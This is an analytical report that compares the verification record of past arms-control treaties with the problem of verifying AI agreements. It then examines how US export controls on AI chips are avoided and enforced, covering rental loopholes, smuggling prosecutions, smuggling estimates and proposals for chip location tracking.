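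The programme came to light only because Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and had to admit inspectors with far wider powers. Even then, it concealed parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological programme for years. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) recounts that these were revealed after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family dispute. Iraq had also planned to cheat with declared material. After invading Kuwait in 1990, it began a crash effort to extract highly enriched uranium from reactor fuel under safeguards, but the war interrupted the work.

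The discovery led to the largest reform in the history of nuclear safeguards. The IAEA began to use powers it already had, such as taking environmental samples, which can reveal traces of enrichment or reprocessing. In 1997 it adopted the Model Additional Protocol, a further agreement that each state can choose to accept. A state that accepts it must declare more, including uranium mines, the manufacture of enrichment equipment and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice and ask to take samples elsewhere.

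The reform was slow and incomplete. The model protocol took six years to agree, and a quarter of a century later many states had still not adopted a protocol based on it. Even where a protocol applies, it takes time to prove that a state is doing no secret nuclear work. For 2021, the IAEA reported that it was still evaluating whether 60 of the 132 states with both a safeguards agreement and a protocol had undeclared nuclear material or activities.

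### North Korea

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. It declared that it had separated plutonium only once, in a small amount, from damaged reactor fuel. The inspectors' samples showed that it had done so several times and must have more plutonium than it had declared. American satellite images also pointed to two undeclared sites that appeared to hold nuclear waste, and in 1993 the IAEA demanded to see them. North Korea refused and gave notice that it would leave the treaty.

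In 1993 North Korea gave notice that it would leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, but it suspended the notice one day before it would have taken effect. In 1994 it agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and new reactors. The agreement collapsed after the United States accused it in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. In January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the treaty. The treaty requires three months' notice, but North Korea claimed that it had only one day left to serve because of the notice it gave in 1993. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006.

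Inspectors found the discrepancy in North Korea within months of their first visit, about 14 years before the country's first nuclear test. Other governments therefore had a long time to respond, and they used it to negotiate. Baker judges that the 1994 agreement probably slowed the programme, since North Korea kept to it for years. But the NPT still allows a member to leave at three months' notice, and a state can spend its years of membership acquiring the skills and equipment it will need afterwards.

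### The Soviet biological weapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons, but it has no inspectors. A member that suspects another of breaking the treaty can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union helped write the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its own biological weapons programme. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes and factories that employed tens of thousands of people and presented itself as a civilian drug and vaccine organisation. Some of its civilian work was real, which made the disguise more convincing. Fermenters and freeze-dryers can be used to make either medicines or weapons, and a laboratory can grow large quantities of a microbe from a small sample.

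The first strong public evidence of the Soviet biological weapons programme came in 1979, when anthrax escaped from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and outside scientists disagreed for years over whether to believe it. In 1989 a senior Biopreparat scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain and described the programme from inside. Russian president Boris Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992, 17 years after the Biological Weapons Convention took effect.

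Russia, Britain and the United States then agreed to visit one another's sites, but the arrangement broke down within a few years. Members of the convention spent six years negotiating an inspection system. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheats and expose commercial and defence secrets. The convention still has no inspection body.

### Russia's 9M729 missile

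The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 km. For the treaty's first 13 years, each side inspected the other's declared sites. After that, the two governments relied on satellites and other intelligence.

According to American intelligence, Russia developed the banned 9M729 cruise missile through tests that each looked permissible. It fired the missile over long distances from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft, and over less than 500 km from a mobile launcher. Together, the tests helped Russia develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. The United States accused Russia publicly in 2014 but did not name the missile until 2017. Russia denied the charge, said the missile's range was below 500 km, and made its own accusations about American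 missile-defence launchers in Europe. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

Baker tentatively concludes that American monitoring was adequate in this case. That is fair if monitoring only has to discover the violation, but Russia had already deployed the missile by the time the treaty ended, and the American withdrawal freed both countries from the limit. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank critical of arms control, argues that Washington is typically reluctant to expose violations and act on them because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The five years between accusation and withdrawal are consistent with this argument, but also with the simpler explanation that a government cannot easily prove its case without revealing how it got its evidence.

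### Syria and the inspections nobody requested

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to retaliate. The convention bans chemical weapons and requires members to declare and destroy their stocks. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which an international operation removed and destroyed.

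Syria's declaration was incomplete. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the convention, found traces of substances that Syria had not listed and heard explanations that did not match the evidence. Syria repeatedly amended its declaration. In 2017, sarin killed dozens of people in the town of Khan Shaykhun, and international investigators held the Syrian government responsible. The other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021. After the government fell in December 2024, its successor offered to cooperate, and the organisation said there might be more than 100 sites to check beyond those Syria had already declared.

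Destroying the declared stock still helped, because it removed most of the weapons Syria was known to have. But a government that gives up 1,300 tonnes looks cooperative, which can make it easier to keep the rest.

To deal with this problem, the convention lets any member request a challenge inspection, which is a short-notice inspection of a site the member considers suspect. The inspected state cannot refuse, and the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the organisation's 41-member executive council vote to stop it. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which has never entered into force, has a weaker rule, under which an inspection could begin only if 30 of 51 council members voted for it.

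In the Chemical Weapons Convention's first quarter-century, no member requested a challenge inspection, in Syria or anywhere else. A government that requests one risks embarrassment if inspectors find nothing, may have to reveal its intelligence, and invites a request in return. Members preferred visits that the host had agreed to. The possibility of a challenge inspection may still deter some cheats, but every year without a request makes it harder for a government to make the first one.

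### How good is the record?

Baker reviewed the history of nuclear verification, mainly as a contractor for OpenAI, to draw lessons for AI treaties. The review divides nuclear agreements into those that stop new states from getting weapons, those that limited American and Russian forces, and those that ban tests. The strongest widely used verification system in each group has had no known major failure. These systems are the IAEA's safeguards with an Additional Protocol, the inspections under the INF Treaty and two later treaties on long-range weapons, and a network, planned to have about 300 stations, that listens for nuclear explosions and samples the air. The network detected all six of North Korea's known tests.

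Weaker nuclear safeguards, those without an Additional Protocol, missed secret facilities in Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran, research in Yugoslavia, and purchases by South Korea. Even so, no state has acquired nuclear weapons while bound by the NPT not to have them, although seven tried. Baker adds that no state has tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a facility under these safeguards, but Iraq's crash effort of 1990 was at least a serious plan to do so.

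The historical record may miss successful cheating. A reviewer writing in 1978 would have found no proven violation of the Biological Weapons Convention, because the anthrax accident had not happened yet. Baker acknowledges this problem but gives two reasons to think few nuclear secrets of this size remain. States usually want others to know they have nuclear weapons, since a secret weapon deters nobody and brings no prestige. New governments also tend to expose their predecessors' programmes, as happened in South Africa.

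Both reasons are weaker for AI. A state might use a forbidden model for espionage or research and benefit most while nobody knows it exists. A new government would also have less reason to give up a model that still worked.

A second problem with the record is that the strongest systems have faced very few attempts to cheat. Even a system that has caught three cheats out of three may have a poor detection rate, since one that catches only 37 per cent would get that result about one time in 20. States also choose whether to accept an Additional Protocol, and those with something to hide have a reason to decline, so the clean record may partly reflect which states accepted.

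Weaker systems therefore provide better evidence, because more states tested them. Inspectors who could visit only declared sites found problems there, as in North Korea. Intelligence, defectors, accidents or war usually exposed secret sites. Baker considers tips from intelligence agencies irreplaceable for finding undeclared nuclear facilities. Inspectors then make those tips more credible, because other governments often will not accept one state's secret evidence as proof.

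### Why states refuse inspectors

States that want an agreement often refuse stronger inspection even when they have nothing to hide. Coe and Vaynman explain that an inspector who looks for forbidden weapons also sees where a base is weak, how many permitted weapons it holds and who guards it. The inspecting state can use that knowledge in an attack.

In their model, an agreement can work only if inspections reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would rather exploit what it learns than keep the agreement. Suppose deterrence requires a detection probability of at least 40 per cent, and inspections become dangerous to the host above 60 per cent. Any level between the two meets both conditions. If the host keeps its military secrets in the buildings being inspected, the safe limit may fall to 30 per cent, and then no level of inspection meets both.

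In the model, a deal is always possible without this conflict, however tempting it is to cheat, because perfect monitoring would reveal a violation at once and leave the other state no worse off than if it had never signed. This is less reassuring for a pause in AI development, where the honest side may have given up progress while it complied.

Iraq in the 1990s is Coe and Vaynman's clearest case. The office that had hidden Iraq's weapons programmes also protected Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to conceal weapons work. Iraq obstructed inspections mostly at these sites. The United States was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had placed people in the inspection teams. Recordings of his meetings show officials discussing whether inspections would endanger the regime. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons, but Iraq no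 longer had any when the United States invaded in 2003.

The INF negotiations show how states can ease the conflict between inspection and secrecy. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty gave inspectors much narrower access. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor checked whether missiles leaving the plant were of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted ones. Both governments knew the inspections would miss some violations, but accepted this limit because the inspections were enough to deter large ones.

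States have also limited only the weapons they could monitor from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit battleships, which took years to build in open dockyards where spies could see them. They could not agree to limit aircraft, because a factory that made civilian planes could quickly switch to bombers.

The dispute over a nuclear test ban ended in a similar way. In the early 1960s, seismometers could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so the United States wanted to inspect suspicious tremors on Soviet territory. It first asked for about 20 inspections a year and came down to seven by 1963. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, who saw inspection as a cover for spying, offered two or three. The two sides never agreed on a number. Their treaty of August 1963 banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, where each side could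 detect them by itself, but did not ban underground tests.

The difference between three and seven inspections could matter. Suppose instruments leave 50 tremors a year unexplained and inspectors choose at random which to investigate. If one tremor is a secret test, seven inspections have a 14 per cent chance of finding it and three have a 6 per cent chance. If five are tests, the chances of finding at least one rise to 55 and 28 per cent. Neither number would have been much use against a single test, but seven inspections might have deterred a state that needed a series of tests.

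Coe and Vaynman's theory explains which agreements are possible better than it explains when governments make them. According to the New Books Network's summary, Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement*, argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can create an opening for arms control. The Soviet change of mind on INF inspections fits both accounts. Under Mikhail Gorbachev, political leaders decided that their generals were using secrecy more to hide waste and incompetence than to hide military strength.

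### What remains in force in late 2026

The treaties with the most detailed inspections have mostly ended. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear forces, expired on 5 February 2026. VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm* reports that it allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Its verification had already failed in 2023, when Russia suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control*. A few Cold War agreements on avoiding accidents and misunderstandings survive, but Kommersant's *Садитесь, тройка!* notes that they do not limit arsenals.

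Some restraint may continue without a treaty. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported informal deal to do nothing drastic for six months. After those six months, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) found no negotiations and no informal agreement. It quoted Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, an American research and advocacy group, who knew of no evidence that the United States had exceeded the old limits but saw signs that it was preparing to expand its forces. *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that the American, Russian and Chinese leaders agreed in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks, but such a statement does not cap any arsenal.

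The NPT, the 1963 test ban and five regional treaties banning nuclear weapons from parts of the world remain in force. The IAEA even inspects specific facilities and materials in India, Israel and Pakistan, which never joined the NPT. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency found that those it checked remained in peaceful use.

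### How far the nuclear analogy holds

Baker is cautiously optimistic about AI. If engineers develop a secure and affordable way to check how chips are used, and governments start with a limited inspection system that is easy to strengthen, the remaining obstacles should resemble ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. Both conditions are hard to meet, and the comparison is stronger in some respects than in others.

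Like fissile material, AI chips are physical and hard to make, and their supply chain is even narrower than uranium's. However, enrichment leaves particles that inspectors can detect, while computing leaves no similar trace. An undeclared enrichment plant is also suspicious in itself, but an undeclared room of chips may have an ordinary commercial purpose.

A significant quantity of chips would be harder to define, too. At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, a training run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 800 chips over a year or about 9,600 in a month. The amount that matters therefore depends on how often inspectors visit. It also falls as algorithms improve, whereas the 8 kg figure for plutonium has stayed the same for decades.

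For model weights, the analogy mostly fails. Nuclear accounting works because removing material from a store leaves a shortage that inspectors can find. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. Weights are more like the microbes in the Soviet programme, since a small sample is enough to produce any amount. Baker's optimism applies only to rules on training with very large numbers of chips and should not be extended to weights that have already escaped.

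Private ownership does not rule out inspection. Many nuclear power companies are private, and the IAEA deals with them through their governments, which require them to account for their nuclear material and admit inspectors. By Coe and Vaynman's reasoning, civilian sites should be easier to inspect than military ones because they usually hold fewer state secrets. Leading AI data centres are an exception, because they hold model weights worth billions of dollars alongside the chips that inspectors want to count, and their owners may also work for the armed forces. Inspectors would need something like the INF sensor, which could confirm compliance and reveal little else.

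The speed of change is a more serious difference. After the discovery in Iraq, the IAEA took six years to agree on a model for stronger inspections, and states took many more years to adopt it. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, it would grow 64-fold in six years. An AI treaty that had to be ratified again for every correction would probably never catch up. This supports Baker's advice to give inspectors flexible powers at the start, though governments may be less willing to sign a treaty whose demands can grow later.

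Civilian use creates the hardest problem. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to restrain military competition without limiting valuable civilian uses of the same technology. Nuclear negotiators could partly avoid this dilemma because most power reactors run on uranium with less than 5 per cent uranium-235, while weapons typically use about 90 per cent, and inspectors can measure the difference. AI is closer to aviation between the wars than to nuclear power, because the same chips can train a permitted model and a forbidden one, and the two jobs may look identical from outside the building. A very large data centre is as hard to hide as a battleship, so states could agree to limit its size and monitor it by satellite. To control what it does, they would have to let inspectors or their instruments inside.

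## How are AI chip export controls evaded?

Unlike arms-control treaties, which bind states that have agreed to them, American export controls on AI chips restrict China without its agreement. They also depend on sellers, shippers and data-centre owners who could often earn more by ignoring them. The controls have been in force since October 2022, long enough to show how people evade a rule on AI hardware.

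### What the controls require

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the US Department of Commerce, runs the controls. A company that wants to send a listed chip to a listed country must apply for a licence, which BIS can refuse, grant, or grant with conditions. The company must also consider the end user, meaning whoever will finally use the chip. Since October 2023, a listed chip for a firm with its headquarters in China has needed a licence even if the chip is going to Singapore.

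The controls still apply to a chip after it leaves the United States. A Malaysian firm that resells a controlled server to a Chinese one is re-exporting it and needs an American licence, even though no American takes part in the sale. American law also covers many products that foreign factories make with American technology, which matters because TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan. In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security extended the controls to more foreign-made products with its *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing*.

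Diversion means moving controlled goods from a permitted user or use to a forbidden one. Several of the controls apply only if the seller has "knowledge" of the forbidden use. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot ignore warning signs. But a seller may have committed no offence if the buyer thoroughly deceived them.

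### How the rules have changed

According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), the first rules, issued on 7 October 2022, covered advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. BIS has revised the rules repeatedly since then, usually to close gaps but sometimes to loosen restrictions.

| Date | Change | What Chinese firms could still do |
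|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for the most advanced chips | Buy versions with slower connections |
| October 2023 | A stricter measure of performance; licences for Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere | Buy weaker chips; rent foreign data centres |
| January 2025 | Chip factories must check their customers more closely; the AI Diffusion Rule sets up worldwide licensing | Keep renting, since BIS said in May that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule |
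| April to August 2025 | A licence requirement for Nvidia's weaker H20 chip, then renewed sales in return for 15 per cent of revenue | Buy the H20 again |
| January 2026 | Case-by-case licences for the much stronger H200 | Buy the H200, if both governments approve |
| November 2026 | Licences for data centres that rent to Chinese firms, and for chips going to several more countries | Rent below a threshold, or inside the United States |

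President Trump reversed the direction of policy in December 2025 by announcing that Nvidia could sell H200 chips to China. In January, BIS began reviewing licence applications individually instead of presuming refusal. According to the Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half the number sold to American customers for domestic use, buyers had to screen their own users, and an independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips. The government also collected a 25 per cent tariff as the chips passed through the country.

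Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. In November it announced, without giving a reason, that it had stopped shipping them. By then Beijing was holding up imports to push Chinese companies towards domestic processors. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong pending China's permission to enter the mainland.

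### Avoiding the rules lawfully

Chinese firms obtained much of the computing power that the controls were meant to deny China without anyone clearly breaking the law. One way they do this is by buying chips before a rule takes effect. In August 2023 the Financial Times reported that four Chinese internet companies had ordered about $5 billion worth of Nvidia chips, partly because they feared tighter controls. BIS can limit such stockpiling by giving little notice. It released its latest rule on 15 November 2026 and brought it into force four days later, with 30 days' grace for goods already on their way. But short notice also gives honest companies little time to work out what a long and complicated rule requires.

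Chipmakers can also design products that fall just under a limit. The 2022 rules covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of its connections to other chips. Nvidia kept the processing speed and slowed the connections to make the A800 and H800 for China. In 2023 BIS dropped the connection test and relied on total processing performance, which is the number of trillions of operations a chip performs per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so it scores about 15,800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368, just below a limit of 2,400.

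The score overstates how much the H20 gives up because it doesn't count memory. The H20 has more and faster memory than the H100, which matters greatly when a company runs a finished model for its users. The 2023 limit therefore restricted training much more than everyday use. Any numerical limit gives chipmakers a reason to design chips that stay under it but remain useful, and regulators correct each limit only after the product has been on sale for months.

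Renting chips abroad has probably been the largest gap in the controls. A company in Beijing can send its data to a data center in Malaysia, train a model there and download the result without moving any chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier advice from the US Bureau of Industry and Security that selling computing capacity as a service fell outside the export rules, because the provider sends the user no goods, software or technology. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand then became some of the largest importers of American AI chips.

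The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) is meant to close this gap by requiring a licence to supply any foreign data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered firms more than a set amount of computing power. Commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops, are exempt. Chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now need a licence too, unless the recipient is an American-headquartered company and the reporting conditions are met. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) reports that a similar requirement applies to the United Arab Emirates.

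The limit is 12 million points of total processing performance, or 758 H100s according to the National Law Review. At the speed assumed earlier, that many chips would take just over a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. The limit applies to a single data centre or a linked group, so a customer could in principle rent less than the limit from each of several unconnected providers. However, a large training run split across them would be slow, and the digital links between the sites could bring them under a single limit.

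Perhaps the most effective part of the rule puts the burden of investigation on the chip seller, who must now obtain the data centre's own know-your-customer checks, including information on who owns its customers. If the data centre will not or cannot supply enough information, the law presumes that the seller knows of a violation until the seller resolves the doubt. Previously, sellers were safer if they asked few questions.

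The National Law Review notes that the new control still does not cover chips rented out from data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported them. Another weakness is that ownership can be hard to trace when chips leave the country. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026) reports a CBS News finding that some Chinese-owned companies in the United States had leased or sold advanced chips to firms in Southeast Asia.

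BIS also claims that some of this renting was already illegal under the 2023 rule on chips "for" a Chinese-headquartered firm. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable, and they are hard to reconcile with the agency's earlier advice. Data centres that already serve Chinese firms above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence. Many of them relied on what officials had told the market, so treating them like smugglers would punish a disagreement about the rule as fraud.

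A Chinese company can also design its own chip and have a foreign factory make it. In 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a circuit made by TSMC, although American rules barred TSMC from supplying Huawei. The Bureau of Industry and Security responded in January 2025 with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which set out the checks it expects from factories and packaging firms. It tightened these checks again in November 2026.

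### Smuggling

Illegal diversion usually involves a buyer who looks legitimate, a country where the chips may lawfully go, and false papers about where they will end up. The largest American case concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a Californian manufacturer. According to AP, prosecutors allege that a co-founder, Yih-Shyan Liaw, and a sales manager in Taiwan, Ruei-Tsang Chang, directed a company in Southeast Asia to order servers worth $2.5 billion in 2024 and 2025. Servers worth at least $510 million allegedly went on to China. The Vanguard USA's *Broker pleads guilty in $2.5B Nvidia server diversion case* dates those diversions to between late April and mid-May 2025, a period of about three weeks.

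An inspection did not stop the alleged scheme. Prosecutors say that Ting-Wei Sun, a Super Micro contractor, helped fill a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers after the real ones had gone to China, and lied to a Commerce Department officer who came to inspect them. The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* reports that Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to break export controls and to obstruct justice. Liaw denies the charges, according to Constantin (2026), *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*. Chang was still a fugitive at the time of the plea. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says the alleged conduct broke its policies.

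In inspection-game terms, the officer's visit had a low chance of detecting the violation because a box with the right label is easy to fake. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by measuring what is inside the container. A chip inspector would need proof from the machine itself that it is the one on the invoice.

On 1 October 2026, a week before Sun's plea, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, who owns a small technology company near Los Angeles. The Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026) alleges that he used false paperwork to send more than $300 million worth of servers to China through third countries. Hindustan Times' *Greg Lui DOJ charges* describes one order from the indictment, in which 27 servers costing $7.6 million went from Los Angeles to Kuala Lumpur and then allegedly to China. Lui is presumed innocent.

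The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas businessman, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company had pleaded guilty in a case called Operation Gatekeeper. They admitted their part in exporting or trying to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. The department also charged two other men and said the network had used straw buyers, who order goods on behalf of someone else, and had relabelled chips under an invented brand. In a separate case, a supplier's compliance review stopped orders worth about $170 million for equipment supposedly bound for Thailand. Such reviews can prevent chips from being diverted, which prosecutions usually come too late to do.

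The delay matters because a chip can be used as soon as it is installed. Lui's alleged shipments were in 2023 and 2024, roughly two years or more before his arrest. At the price in the order above, $300 million would buy about 1,060 servers, or 8,500 chips if each server held eight. If those were H100s, they could complete a training run of 10^25 FLOP in about five weeks. The arrest may deter other brokers, but it came too late to prevent the chips from being used.

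Heavy sentences also don't deter everyone involved. Lui faces up to 50 years in prison, according to CBS News' *LA County man accused of smuggling $300 million of computer servers*. That is a strong deterrent for somebody who lives in California, but it has much less effect on a broker who can stay beyond the reach of US authorities, and almost none on a buyer in China, whose government regards the controls as illegitimate.

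### How many chips get through?

Court cases show only the schemes that investigators have found. To estimate the total, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, collected public reports of smuggling. It concluded in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips had reached China illegally in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because buyers and sellers hide their trades and some reports may describe the same chips.

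Prices and sales in China offer a rough check on the CNAS estimate. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that at least $1 billion worth of banned Nvidia chips had reached China in three months, and that a server with eight Nvidia B200 chips sold there for up to about $490,000. At that price, $1 billion would buy servers containing about 16,000 B200s, which have the processing power of 37,000 H100s. That rate would supply about 150,000 H100-equivalents a year, close to CNAS's median. The match is only suggestive, because the two figures cover different years and both rely on reports from traders.

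China could also buy Nvidia's H20 chips legally, and the research firm SemiAnalysis forecast in 2024 that Nvidia would deliver more than a million of them to China that year. By BIS's score, a million H20s have the processing power of about 150,000 H100s. If the smuggled chips were mostly H100s or similar, the median estimate of 140,000 implies that smuggling supplied nearly as much raw processing power as all the legal H20s. At the low end of the CNAS range, it would have supplied only a fifteenth as much.

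Licensed sales could far exceed smuggling. An H200 has the same processing score as an H100, so the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong have more than four times the computing power of the chips smuggled in a year, by the median estimate. A government that allows sales on that scale has more reason to worry about its own licensing policy than about smugglers.

There is also evidence that restricted chips reach Chinese developers. The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts* reports that a study of leading Chinese open-weight models found numerical patterns in their weights that suggest training on Blackwell chips, the generation that includes the B200. Such patterns may reveal the type of chip but not where it was, so smuggled chips in China and rented ones in Malaysia could leave the same trace.

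BIS has few resources for a trade of this size. Its annual budget in 2024 and 2025 was about $191 million for all controlled exports, not just AI chips. The servers allegedly diverted in three weeks of the Super Micro case were worth more than two and a half times that amount. CNAS found that a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia, where most of the alleged routes run. Congress raised the budget to about $235 million for 2026, which pays for more inspectors but cannot by itself make them harder to deceive during a warehouse visit.

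### Checking where a chip is

A location check could help detect fake inventories. A trusted server at a known place sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange took. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 km in a millisecond. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 3,000 km there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 km of the server.

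Suppose the server is in Singapore. Hainan, the southernmost Chinese province, is nearly 2,000 km away, so a chip that responds this quickly cannot be there or on the mainland. Congestion or a deliberate delay can only make the chip seem farther away than it is. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case would have failed the test because they contained no working chip to sign the response.

The method works much less well near a border. Hanoi is about 150 km from China, so a server there would need to receive the chip's answer within one thousandth of a second to rule out a Chinese location, and ordinary network delays are often longer. The check also fails if someone extracts the secret key and answers from another machine. If a chip never answers, its location remains unknown, although the lack of an answer can prompt an inspection. Even a correct location does not show who is renting the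 chip or what it is computing, so the check cannot close the gap left by chips rented in foreign data centres.

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require some form of chip tracking. *US lawmakers criticize Nvidia decision to reinstate Huang as CEO* (Shepardson, Morgan and Rozen, 2026) reports that the bill would also require chipmakers to tell the government if they suspect that chips have reached forbidden users. Nvidia has resisted compulsory controls inside its chips. In August 2025 it publicly opposed "kill switches" and backdoors, arguing that hackers could exploit them. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

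The objection about backdoors is strongest against a mechanism that can disable a chip remotely. A chip can send a signed reply to a timing request without such a mechanism, although any added software creates some risk. The claim that tracking is infeasible now looks weaker. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) quotes Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, as saying that Nvidia's representatives told him they could track chips. Foster had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. On 30 November, however, Nvidia announced that specialist cloud companies outside the United States would have to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track the location of processors for government audits.

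It is less certain that the law would require a good check. The draft that Newsroom America describes would accept inspections, statements from companies or timed signals. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out in the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the committee version of March 2026 refers to "periodic" inspections and does not require them to be random. The Super Micro case supports this criticism, since people who know when an inspector is coming have time to prepare a warehouse. The same version gives the government up to a year to impose the first requirements. If the world's stock of chips doubled every year, factories would make as many chips in that time as exist today.

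By 4 December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the last of the necessary committee leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for half a century. The package also included the AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which would press allies to restrict chipmaking equipment. Both chambers still had to pass the package.

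### The Cold War precedent

The United States has tried to control technology with its allies before. From 1950 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, known as CoCom, kept lists of goods that its members, eventually 17 of them, agreed not to sell to communist countries. Any member could block an exception. CoCom had no police or courts, so enforcement depended on each government's willingness to investigate its own exporters.

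In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape large ship propellers very precisely. Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The export papers described a simpler machine that the rules allowed. An employee of the trading company that had arranged the deal reported it to CoCom in December 1985, after the machines had been delivered. Japan's first inquiry accepted the company's denials, and the authorities acted only in 1987, under American pressure.

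Japan gave two executives suspended sentences and fined the company two million yen, small penalties for a sale worth about $17 million. The US Congress then barred Toshiba Machine and Kongsberg's trading arm from the American market for three years, a far greater loss. Japan and Norway also tightened their own enforcement. The lesson for chips is that the US can punish a foreign supplier by cutting off its access to the American market when the supplier's own government will not punish it. The 2026 rule applies similar pressure to governments, by threatening import restrictions and tighter licensing for countries that tolerate evasion.

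American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, which the US Navy would have to spend billions of dollars to track. Critics replied that Soviet submarines were already getting quieter before the machines arrived, partly because an American spy ring had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear them. Both may be right, since the sale may have sped up progress that would have come anyway.

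Evasion does less to undermine export controls on AI chips than controls on milling machines. A handful of milling machines can shape propellers for a whole fleet for many years, so one successful sale may defeat the control. Each smuggled chip adds only its own computing power, and newer models soon outperform it. A control on chips can therefore miss many shipments and still reduce the total computing power that buyers obtain.

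### Do leaky controls still work?

Supporters of the controls accept that some chips get through but argue that the controls still slow China's AI development and limit its scale. The black market offers some evidence for this. The Financial Times put the premium on smuggled B200 servers at about 50 per cent, so a buyer with a fixed budget gets about a third fewer chips. Nvidia also says it denies service and support to diverted systems. Chinese executives, who have little obvious reason to exaggerate their own companies' difficulties, have also described the controls as a constraint. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not a lack of money. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the November 2026 rule "sets everyone back in China".

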